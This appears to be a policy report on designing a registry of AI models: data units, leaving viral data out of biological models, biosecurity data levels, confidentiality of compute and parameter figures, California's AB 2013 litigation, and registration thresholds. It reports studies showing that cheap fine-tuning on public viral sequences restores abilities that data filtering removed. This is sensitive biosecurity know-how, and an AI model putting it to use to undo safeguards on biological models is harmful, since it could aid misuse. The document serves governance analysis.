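Evo 2 treats each nucleotide as a token, so its 9.3 trillion tokens are 9.3 trillion nucleotides. Other DNA models cut sequences into longer pieces. With six nucleotides per token, the same data would be 1.55 trillion tokens, and training a model of the same size on it would take about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 2.25 × 10^24. If the pieces overlap, with each starting one nucleotide after the last, the count stays close to 9.3 trillion. A gene of 900 nucleotides could therefore be 900 tokens in one DNA model and 150 in another, while the protein it codes for would be about 300 tokens in a model that treats each amino acid as a token.

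The number of nucleotides per token can determine whether a model counts as "primarily" biological. Suppose a dataset contains 6 trillion nucleotides of DNA and 4 trillion tokens of text. With one nucleotide per token, 60 percent of the tokens are biological. With six per token, the share falls to 20 percent for the same dataset.

A registry should ask for dataset sizes in nucleotides and amino acids, because these units mean the same thing for every developer. Repeated data also affects compute estimates. For ESM3, 6 × 98 billion parameters × 771 billion tokens gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of the published compute. This is probably because 771 billion is the number of unique tokens and the model processed about 1.8 trillion in total.

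The amount of training data alone can still mislead, because a trillion nucleotides from one part of a genome aren't equivalent to a trillion from another. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that protein models learn from the 2 percent of human DNA that codes for proteins, whereas DNA models also learn from the other 98 percent, which includes the regions that control gene activity. Evo 2's developers found that raw genomes of complex organisms, which are mostly non-coding, made poor training data, so they concentrated on regions in and near genes.

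### Leaving hazardous data out

Brixi and colleagues left out of Evo 2's training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. They then tested whether this had weakened the model. It predicted genomes of this kind poorly, and its scores did not correlate with how well variants of human viral proteins worked in the laboratory. When the team tried to generate such proteins with the model, the results were effectively random.

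This was good evidence that Evo 2 lacked the ability, but weaker evidence that the exclusion was the cause, because nobody had trained an identical model on data that included the viruses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each. At each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on versions with more or fewer viral proteins removed.

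Removing all viral proteins hurt performance on viruses and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Each model's score reflects how well it ranked mutations by their effect, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The score on viruses fell by 0.124 for the largest model and 0.068 for the one with 650 million parameters. The smaller models showed no significant fall, mainly because they had little ability on viruses to begin with. From the smallest model to the largest, performance on viral mutations improved only 36 percent as much with filtering as without it, while performance on other mutations improved 99 percent as much.

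The hazardous data, proteins from viruses that infect humans, made up only 0.11 percent of the dataset, while all viral proteins and their close relatives made up 4.8 percent. Removing the smaller group raised the 650-million-parameter model's loss on viral proteins by 0.102, and removing the larger group raised it by 0.161. The smaller group accounted for nearly two-thirds of the effect but only about a fortieth of the removed data, so a registry that ignored any type of data below 1 percent of the total would have missed it.

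Maiwald and colleagues then tried to restore the lost ability by fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing data. It came back almost completely at every model size. The 3-billion-parameter model needed the most compute, at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is under $80 of rented computing and about 0.4 percent of the compute used to train the model originally. The compute needed rose with model size, so filtering might hold up better in much larger models, though the experiment can't show how much better. These figures exclude the effort of finding suitable data, which was small here because the sequences are public.

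Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in an earlier study of Evo 2 itself, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They fine-tuned the smaller version on viral genomes for 28.9 hours on one H100 chip, which raised its score for ranking mutations in human viruses from 0.034 to 0.164. The new score is still low, but it is close to that of a protein model whose developers had not excluded viruses. Fine-tuning on some species in a genus (a group of closely related species) quickly improved predictions for another species in that genus left out of the training data. Improvement carried over much less from one genus to another: about 20 percent in one test and nothing significant in the other.

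Both studies measured prediction, and neither shows that anyone could use these models to make a dangerous virus. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects such scores to real biological risk.

The value of knowing about a data exclusion depends on who can change the model. If only the developer has the weights, leaving out viral data is a meaningful safeguard. If anyone can download the weights, as with Evo 2, a user with the right data can undo the exclusion without filing anything, and the registry entry describes only the model as released. Officials should therefore read the data field together with the openness field.

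Fine-tuning also exposes a weakness in the 2024 proposal's 20 percent rule for new versions, since restoring the viral knowledge took less than 1.4 billion tokens on top of 315 billion. The proposal would also require a new entry for a version that scored much higher on a test of dangerous abilities, but a suitable test may not exist for biological models. The registry should require a developer to update its entry whenever it adds a hazardous category of data, however small the amount.

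### Grading data by hazard

That rule needs a list of hazardous categories, and biosecurity researchers have started to write one. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two sets of levels don't correspond.

| Level | Data it covers, in outline | Proposed control on access |
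|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, the vast majority | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access with logs |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist or avoid detection | Accredited users |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
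| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse than the natural forms in these respects | Screening in advance, in a secure computing environment |

The levels rest on the assumption that a model's abilities closely follow the information in its data, and in particular that measurements of what a virus does matter more than its sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and say they would have to revise the scheme if large sequence models generalised well enough. The experiments give the assumption some support. In Maiwald and colleagues' 650-million-parameter models, removing some viral families had little effect on the others. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that the categories shouldn't be as narrow as a single species, because models generalise easily between closely related species.

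More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on a narrow band of biological data, following a conference at Asilomar in California. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues argued for these controls in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026). Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) contrasts the proposal with the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up research by training AI on very large scientific datasets.

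The main objection to restricting biological data is that it would hinder open science. Sharing data lets other scientists check results and respond quickly to outbreaks. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes US guidance that favours open repositories for federally funded research, with protection for sensitive data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept much of the case for openness. They would control only newly created data, and would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak.

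Scientists also have reason to worry that applying for data will be slow and unpredictable. The US National Institutes of Health committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer, and researchers have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose guaranteed deadlines, independent appeals and an expert Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. They criticise older policies for asking scientists to judge what is "reasonably anticipated", but use the same phrase to define every level above BDL-0. Until a board replaces that phrase with named viral families and types of measurement, two honest laboratories could grade the same dataset differently.

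A registry could use the levels without most of these drawbacks, because it would only record what a developer had used. Scientists would not have to wait for permission to download a genome. Only the few developers whose models are large enough to register would have to classify their data, and public databases already label most sequences by species. Developers of general-purpose models would have more work, because they would also have to find sequences in web crawls. A program can find long runs of DNA letters fairly easily, but protein sequences use 20 letters and look more like ordinary text.

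Officials could grade the tools instead of the data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes risk levels for tools and checks on who may use the riskier ones. Grading tools is closer to what officials care about, but someone has to assess each tool first, while developers can report their data without waiting for an assessment.

### A box, an amount or a graded list

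Maiwald and colleagues' models are a good test of the options because they are nearly identical except for the viral data. Each entry below is for a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Yes-or-no box for biological data | Tokens processed | Highest hazard level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all proteins | Yes | 315 billion | BDL-1 |
| Trained without viral proteins | Yes | 315 billion | BDL-0 |
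| Trained without them, then fine-tuned on them | Yes | about 316 billion | BDL-1 |

Only the hazard level in the last column separates the filtered model from the other two. The checkbox is the same for all three, and their token counts differ by well within a 5 percent tolerance. But a student's small model and one with 100 times the data would have the same hazard level, so an official also needs to know the amount of data. The checkbox is useful only as a first question that lets most developers skip the rest.

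Developers should therefore report the amount of unique biological data, in nucleotides, amino acids, structures and measurements, and the highest hazard level included. For BDL-2 and above, they should also report the amount at each level, with no minimum, because these datasets are small and seldom enter training data by accident. BDL-1 should have a modest reporting minimum, since almost any web crawl will contain a few viral sequences. Developers should also say whether they deliberately removed any data.

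Chemical data needs a similar list, though there is much less evidence to base it on. The 2024 list has a box for toxicity and volatility, but drug developers routinely use toxicity data to reject unsafe compounds, so a tick would usually mean only that a model helps to design medicines. The Chemical Weapons Convention already sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients into three schedules according to the risk they pose. A registry could ask how many compounds with measured toxicity a developer used, and whether any were on those schedules. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent of the virus experiments to measure how much capability a model loses when its developer leaves those compounds out.

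## What the fields reveal together: secrecy and public access

A government that collects exact figures for compute, parameters, tokens and hazardous data has to decide who may read them. It can't decide one field at a time, because readers can estimate some figures from others. For a dense model, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens processed, so anyone who knows two of the three can estimate the third.

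### From two numbers to a third

Suppose a registry published the training compute and token count for Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 15.6 trillion, but kept the parameter count secret. A competitor would need one division:

3.8 × 10^25 / (6 × 1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 4.06 × 10^11

The answer, 406 billion, is almost exactly right, but only because the compute figure itself comes from this formula. Starting from the hardware-based estimate of 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP gives 470 billion, which is 16 percent too high but close enough to be useful. Rounding both published figures to one significant digit, 4 × 10^25 and 20 trillion, gives little protection, since the estimate is then 333 billion.

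Two things make the inference harder for newer models. With a sparse model, the division gives only the active parameters, so a competitor could work out DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters but not its total of 671 billion. And if the compute figure includes post-training, dividing it by pretraining tokens overestimates the active parameters. The model in the earlier example, with 6 × 10^25 FLOP in total and 50 trillion pretraining tokens, would appear to have 200 billion active parameters, twice the correct number.

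A registry that recorded compute and tokens separately for each stage would remove this second protection. Officials want that breakdown so that they can check one entry against another by dividing compute by tokens. A competitor would do the same division, so making an entry easier to verify also means it reveals more if it leaks.

### What a competitor could do with the figures

The active parameter count is probably the most valuable of the three, because it shows roughly what a model costs to run. Each token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, or 8.1 × 10^11 operations for Llama 3.1 405B. A competitor could convert the operation count into a cost per million tokens and compare that with the developer's prices to estimate how far the developer could afford to cut them.

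The ratio of tokens to parameters shows how the developer divided its compute. Meta used about 39 tokens per parameter, nearly twice Chinchilla's 20, which suggests that it accepted somewhat less efficient training in exchange for a model that was cheaper to serve. If the competitor also knew the training cluster's capacity, another field in the 2024 proposal, it could estimate how long training took. At a peak of 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s and 40 percent utilisation, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 44 days.

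A token count alone reveals much less. A competitor could learn roughly how much data the developer thought worth using, and a jump from 15 to 30 trillion tokens between versions would show that the developer had found more data or decided that repeating the old data was worthwhile. But the competitor could not learn where the data came from, how the developer filtered it or how it weighted the sources, all of which greatly affect capability. A more precise count adds almost nothing, since no competitor would change its plans on learning that the count was 15.6 trillion rather than 16 trillion, and switching tokenizers changes the count by more than that.

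Developers of open models seem more willing to disclose how much data they used than where it came from or what it contained. For the 27 open-weight releases in *What Carries Forward?*, developers disclosed the size of the pretraining data in 23 cases, but adequately described how they acquired it in only five and never gave a breakdown by subject. These developers had already released their weights, so they had less reason than others to hide a model's scale.

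### What developers publish now

Developers of closed models publish much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

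The fall is partly due to harder questions, since 55 indicators were new and the team had tightened others. But some companies also stopped publishing figures. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute (6 × 10^23 FLOP) in 2024 but not in 2025.

The table gives the percentage of indicators that nine of the companies met in the three areas closest to a registry's fields. "Data properties" covers size, languages, subjects, outside access and whether others could recreate the dataset.

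| Company and model | Data acquisition | Data properties | Compute | Disclosed data size? | Disclosed compute for the final run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 58 | 40 | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17 | 20 | 44 | Yes | No |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33 | 20 | 22 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17 | 20 | 11 | Yes | No |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33 | 0 | 11 | No | No |
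| xAI, Grok 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 | No | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Average of all 13 | 31 | 15 | 26 | 5 of 13 | 2 of 13 |

Wan and colleagues observe that the models thought to have used the most compute come from the developers that disclose least about it. Officials would therefore learn most from a registry about the companies that matter most to them. IBM's full marks show that a company can publish all of this, but a frontier developer might lose more by doing so. IBM put the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, so it had far less to protect.

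### The case for secrecy

Trade-secret law protects information only while it stays secret. If a government forces a company to publish a secret, the company loses that protection permanently, even if a court later strikes down the law. Competitors benefit, including foreign ones that the law doesn't bind and that publish nothing in return. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers already halve their lag by following the leaders' proven methods. Exact figures for each new model would make those methods easier to follow. Companies also have less reason to invest in discoveries that they expect to have to publish.

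Legal exposure is the second concern. Anthropic settled the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic* for $1.5 billion. Courts are still working out when training on protected works is lawful, so a developer that lists its sources can't know whether it is admitting to infringement, and the developer that discloses the most may attract the most lawsuits. A country might reasonably refuse to shield companies from liability for real infringement, but it should still worry about a rule that punishes candour. This concern applies only to sources, because using 15.6 trillion tokens or 10^26 FLOP is not in itself grounds for a lawsuit.

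The third concern is theft. A registry puts every leading developer's figures in one place, so a thief has to break into one agency instead of several companies. McKernon and colleagues would therefore keep most hardware details out of the registry. They warn that a leak could help saboteurs, spies and hackers, spread advanced training techniques, and encourage developers to race one another. Companies that regard their hardware as a competitive advantage would also resist a law requiring these details.

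The paper's main example of poor government security is the Office of Personnel Management breach, which it traces to hackers based in China. It also mentions a nun and two pacifists who got into a facility holding 100 tons of enriched uranium and stayed for several hours.

The breach is a good reason not to collect data center locations, since hackers can't steal records an agency doesn't hold. It is a weaker reason to leave out compute and token counts. Those figures would help a competitor plan, but they don't include the model itself, and stealing one frontier model's weights would do far more damage than stealing every number in the registry. The most worrying field is the hazard level of a model's biological data, because a thief could use it to identify which weights are worth stealing.

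### The case for publication

With a confidential registry, the public has to trust that officials read the entries and act on them. An agency might lack staff or grow too close to the companies it oversees, and nobody outside could tell. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what people can learn about systems that are becoming part of their daily lives, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly. McKernon and colleagues list less public scrutiny among the advantages of a private registry, because it makes the registry quicker to set up. Less scrutiny does speed up setup, but it is also what advocates of publication object to.

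Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare a public summary of training data to the list of ingredients on food. They point out that businesses need to know what is in the AI they buy, since they may be liable, for example, if a hiring tool discriminates. They also cite researchers who found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind an early image generator. That discovery is a strong argument for letting outsiders inspect datasets but a weak one for publishing summaries, because the researchers had access to the data itself, and no token count or list of categories would have revealed the material.

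Researchers have a better claim to the numbers. Epoch AI found the error in DeepMind's scaling-law constants only because it could recover the data from a chart DeepMind had published. If exact compute and token counts were public, outsiders could catch false or careless entries in the same way, at no cost to the government. They could also estimate how much of AI's progress comes from scale and how much from better methods without having to guess the figures for the most important models, as they do today.

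Copyright holders want to know whether a company used their work. The Center for Investigative Reporting, the nonprofit newsroom that publishes *Mother Jones*, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024 for using its articles without permission or payment. It has since filed a brief defending California's disclosure law, according to Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI’s Lawsuit*. A newsroom can hardly enforce its rights against a company that won't say what it copied. To find out, a publisher would need to know the sources of the data, but the 2024 proposal leaves these out, and the fields it includes would not help.

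### California's AB 2013

California already requires some generative AI developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites, addressing twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The law, AB 2013, was signed in September 2024 and has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers whose generative AI is publicly available to Californians.

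The law requires developers to disclose the number of data points, which they may give as a general range. They must also describe the types of labels in labelled datasets and the general characteristics of unlabelled ones. Other required topics include sources or owners, copyright status, licences, personal information and synthetic data. Developers don't have to disclose compute or parameters, so the published ranges alone aren't enough to calculate a model's size.

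The law doesn't define a data point for text, so a developer could truthfully count a web page of 1,000 tokens as one data point or as 1,000. The summaries also give limited help to individual creators. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), an illustrator might learn a dataset's source and when the developer collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

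xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California over its training data law on December 29, 2025. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under three amendments to the US Constitution. Under the First, xAI argues that the state is forcing it to speak and discriminating against its viewpoint. Under the Fifth, it argues that the state is taking its property by destroying its trade secrets. Its complaint calls training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Under the Fourteenth, it argues that the law is too vague to follow.

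The trade-secret argument is strongest for data sources, because a competitor that learned of an unusual archive could license it too, and the first company would lose its head start. The argument is weak for data size and type. xAI's European summary for Grok 4.5 already places its text, image, audio and video data in the highest size bands, and a general range disclosed in California need not reveal more. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are complying with AB 2013, although that may only show that a vague summary satisfies the law.

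The outcome of the First Amendment claim depends largely on how strict a test the courts apply. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* sets out the choices:

| Test | What the state must show, in outline | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law advances an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary | The district court applied it |
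| Rational basis | The law has a reasonable connection to a legitimate interest | California and several of its supporters |

In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that he decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, so this was not a final ruling on whether the law is valid.

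On appeal, xAI called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, describes the judges as sceptical and says they cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision as of November 28, so the March ruling was still the latest.

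A confidential registry would avoid most of the trade-secret argument. It would not entirely avoid the First Amendment argument, because developers would still have to make statements to the government. Courts might well be more lenient, though, about a private filing of plain numbers. Transformer reports that lawyers are concerned a broad ruling for xAI could endanger other AI transparency laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

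### Four ways to control access

| Design | What people outside government see | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully public | Every field | Outsiders can find errors and do research | Competitors see everything, and nobody can undo a mistake |
| Confidential, with a public list of names | Whether a model is registered | Least resistance from developers | Nobody outside can check the entries or the officials |
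| Tiers by recipient | Different fields for officials, experts and developers | Experts can help without a general release | More people can leak, and some facts are hard to sort |
| Public bands, private exact figures | Rough scale | The public can follow trends | Outsiders can't check exact entries |

McKernon and colleagues chose the second design, but if the registration thresholds are public, even a list of names shows that each listed model has crossed at least one of them. Developers must also register before release, so if officials updated the list immediately, it could reveal unreleased products to anyone who guessed their names. Officials could prevent this by adding each name on the day the model is released.

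Kolt and colleagues proposed a tiered scheme in which only governments see details such as compute. A developer would receive other companies' risk information only if it contributed its own, which rewards participation and prevents free riding. Kolt and colleagues admit that development details and risk information overlap. For example, a model's use of data on dangerous viruses is both a development detail and evidence of a risk.

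They also suggest giving different agencies different information, so that biosecurity specialists would get the biological entries. Splitting the registry this way would limit how much a thief could take in one breach. Sharing the same entry among many agencies has the opposite effect, so it needs a secure channel. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that US states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

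Public bands give outsiders a sense of a model's scale, but they must be wide enough that nobody can closely estimate its parameter count from its compute and token count. Suppose the boundaries for compute are 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and those for tokens are 10, 30 and 100 trillion. Llama 3.1 405B would fall between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and between 10 and 30 trillion tokens. From those bands, a competitor could conclude only that the model had between 170 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, a range too wide to reveal what it costs to run.

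Averages are riskier than bands because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose a registry reports that three new models used an average of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and two of the developers have published their own figures, 4 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25. Anyone can calculate that the third model used 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. National statistics offices withhold totals that cover too few companies for this reason, and a registry would have to do the same.

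### Which fields suit which readers

A sensible registry would use different designs for different fields, because the fields differ in what they would reveal to a competitor and in who could use them.

| Field | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, model name, openness, kinds of input and output | Everyone | Customers need most of it, and developers usually publish it |
| Training compute and amount of unique data | Bands for everyone, exact figures for officials | Bands show trends without revealing the model's size |
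| Kinds of source, such as licensed data or web crawls | Everyone | European law already requires much of this |
| Parameters, and compute and tokens for each stage | Officials, then everyone after a delay | Together they reveal running costs and how the developer used its compute |
| Shares of code and synthetic data | Officials and accredited researchers | They reveal part of the recipe but are useful for research |
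| Hazard level and amount of biological data | Biosecurity officials and cleared experts | Publishing them could guide a thief or a malicious user |
| Total capacity of the training cluster | Officials | It helps them check the compute but reveals how fast a developer can train |
| Data center locations and detailed equipment lists | Nobody; the registry should not collect them | A leak could do serious harm, and officials don't need them to check an entry |

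Developers of open-weight models have usually already disclosed the models' parameter counts, and often the token counts too. They should be able to make those entries public from the start, since keeping them confidential would protect nothing.

Publishing the exact figures for closed models after about three years would inform researchers while doing developers little harm. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a competitor could match a three-year-old model with one twenty-seventh of the original compute, and would gain little from knowing how the developer had divided that compute. The delay should not apply to the hazard levels, because an old model trained on dangerous biological data can still be dangerous, particularly if anyone can download its weights.

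Legislators need to write such a delay into the law before developers file anything. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data submitted to register pesticides, the US Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property. It held that disclosing Monsanto's data could be a taking that required compensation if the law had guaranteed confidentiality when the company filed it, but not if the company had known that the government might disclose it. A government that promised permanent secrecy to win developers' support for a registry might therefore have to compensate them if it later made their entries public.

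## Which models must be registered, when, and how entries are updated

Besides knowing who will read its entry, a developer needs to know in advance whether it has to file one. Under the 2024 proposal, a developer must register a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- training used at least 10^14 tokens (100 trillion)
- the model runs with at least 10^12 active parameters (a trillion)
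- training took at least 10^23 FLOP, and the model was built for a high-risk field such as biology or has proved able to make such a field easier to enter

McKernon and colleagues set the first three numbers just above those of the models then in use, so developers would have no old models to register, but the registry would still cover the next generation. The compute figure is the same as in President Biden's 2023 executive order.

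| Condition | Largest model McKernon and colleagues cite | Room above it | Models over the line in Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, about 10^25 | Tenfold | Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 |
| 10^14 tokens | Llama 3.1 405B, 1.6 × 10^13 | Sixfold | gpt-oss-120b |
| 10^12 active parameters | None; they knew only total counts for some models | Unknown | None known |

The margin for compute was probably smaller than it looks, since Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra was trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the 10^26 threshold. A registry that opened in September 2024 would have had no general-purpose models until February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, the first model over 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

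The three models in the first row are a minimum, because in August 2026 Epoch AI had no compute estimates for that year's leading closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Its estimates also change. A list from mid-2025 put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold, but the 2026 figure is 3.8 × 10^26. The older list also put Claude Opus 4 above the threshold, based on a speculative estimate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold dataset sizes and parameter counts, so outsiders can't confidently fill in the other two rows either.

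### Whether the token and parameter tests add anything

Training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens, so a model trained on 10^14 tokens reaches 10^26 FLOP when it has

10^26 / (6 × 10^14) ≈ 1.67 × 10^11

or about 167 billion active parameters. Any larger model that passes the token test has already passed the compute test. The token test matters only for smaller models trained for a very long time.

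The one known example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 116.8 billion parameters, of which OpenAI says 5.1 billion are active for each token. Epoch AI lists it as trained on 1.5 × 10^14 tokens but with only 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute threshold. The next-largest dataset on Epoch AI's list, which ends in August 2025, has 3.6 × 10^13 tokens.

It is uncertain whether even gpt-oss-120b meets the token threshold. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours of training. At 40 percent utilisation, that implies about 196 trillion tokens if the chips ran at 8 bits, but 98 trillion, just under the threshold, if they ran at 16. The proposal also doesn't specify whether repeated tokens count. The test also misses the small models that matter most. DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4-Pro meet none of the three general conditions, though both score higher than gpt-oss-120b on Epoch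 AI's capability index.

The parameter test adds less, because a model with 10^12 active parameters reaches the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, or 17 per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on 20 per parameter and most developers now use more, so a trillion-parameter model would almost always meet the compute threshold anyway. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong discussion, includes an estimate that a developer would want about 1.2 trillion active parameters for a run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the compute threshold. A registry should record token and parameter counts but drop both as entry conditions.

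### Two kinds of drift

A fixed compute threshold becomes easier to reach each year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site could complete over 20 such runs a month. At 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP per run, the whole site could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a week. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time to about 15 hours.

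In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and over 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to either raise a fixed threshold or cope with many more models. The projection may prove too high in the short run, since Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP.

Better methods cause a different kind of drift, because a model below the threshold can now outperform older models above it. These are Epoch AI's figures:

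| Model | Released | Training compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 137.6 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 139.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 149.7 |

The proposal would require entries for the two weaker models but not the two stronger ones. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but V4-Pro's parameter and token counts are public. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining if OpenAI had continued its earlier pattern of scaling up each generation.

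The two kinds of drift call for opposite changes to the threshold. Officials would have to raise it to keep the number of entries manageable, but lower it to keep catching models as capable as the first ones registered. McKernon and colleagues say only that the criteria will need continual changes. Their stated goal is to list every model that could cause significant harm or disruption, which favours lowering the threshold. That would add entries, but a registry office should be able to handle a few hundred, and Epoch AI counted 33 models known or thought to be above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025.

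### Relative thresholds, capability tests and rules for companies

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability, which compute measures less reliably over time. Epoch AI similarly defines frontier models as those that were in the top 10 by training compute when they were released.

A ranking makes a poor legal rule because a developer can't know its place without knowing its competitors' secret figures. The registry would have to convert the ranking into a compute threshold and publish it, perhaps once a year. Suppose the threshold were a tenth of the largest registered run. If that run were Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-5 would have to be registered but V4-Pro would not. Publishing the exact threshold would reveal the size of the largest run,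 so officials would have to round it heavily. A more basic objection is that a relative threshold rises whenever a company trains a new largest model, even though the models that drop below the threshold are no safer than before.

Capability tests measure what a model can do, rather than estimating it from compute. McKernon and colleagues would prefer them but judged them inadequate in 2024. The tests have improved, but a developer can't run one until the model exists, and the results are too imprecise for a legal threshold. If the threshold were 150 on Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 would be just above it and V4-Pro just below, though the uncertainty ranges of their scores overlap almost completely. A high score works better as an additional reason to register a model below the compute threshold.

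A rule could also apply to companies. Any company that used more than, for example, 10^27 FLOP a year on AI research and training would have to register all its models above a much lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP. The largest data center of late 2025 could do about twenty GPT-4-scale runs a month, or about 5 × 10^27 FLOP a year, so it would reach 10^27 FLOP in roughly ten weeks. A company would know in advance that the rule applied to it and couldn't avoid it by splitting one run into several. The rule would cover gpt-oss-120b without a token test, and probably most of the 2026 Claude models. Outsiders could check roughly which companies qualify, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of the compute that five leading developers use. Officials would need to exclude compute used to serve customers, or the rule would cover companies that only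 run other people's models.

A company-level threshold of 10^27 FLOP would miss efficient small developers, because a company could train a hundred models the size of V4-Pro before reaching it. A registry therefore needs both a low threshold for the largest companies and a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP for everyone else, which officials review each year.

### Registration before release

McKernon and colleagues chose to require registration before public release because the figures are final by then and developers don't have to report experiments they abandon. Release also exposes the model to far more people who might misuse it.

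Their own comparisons support an earlier date. Drug companies in the United States register before clinical trials begin, pesticide makers before they start manufacturing, and nuclear operators from the design phase. In all three industries, they write, registration comes before the product can harm the public. They concede that an AI model could do harm before release, if its developer lost control of it during testing or someone stole its weights. They would leave reporting during development to later policy, because it needs more government capacity and more cooperation from companies.

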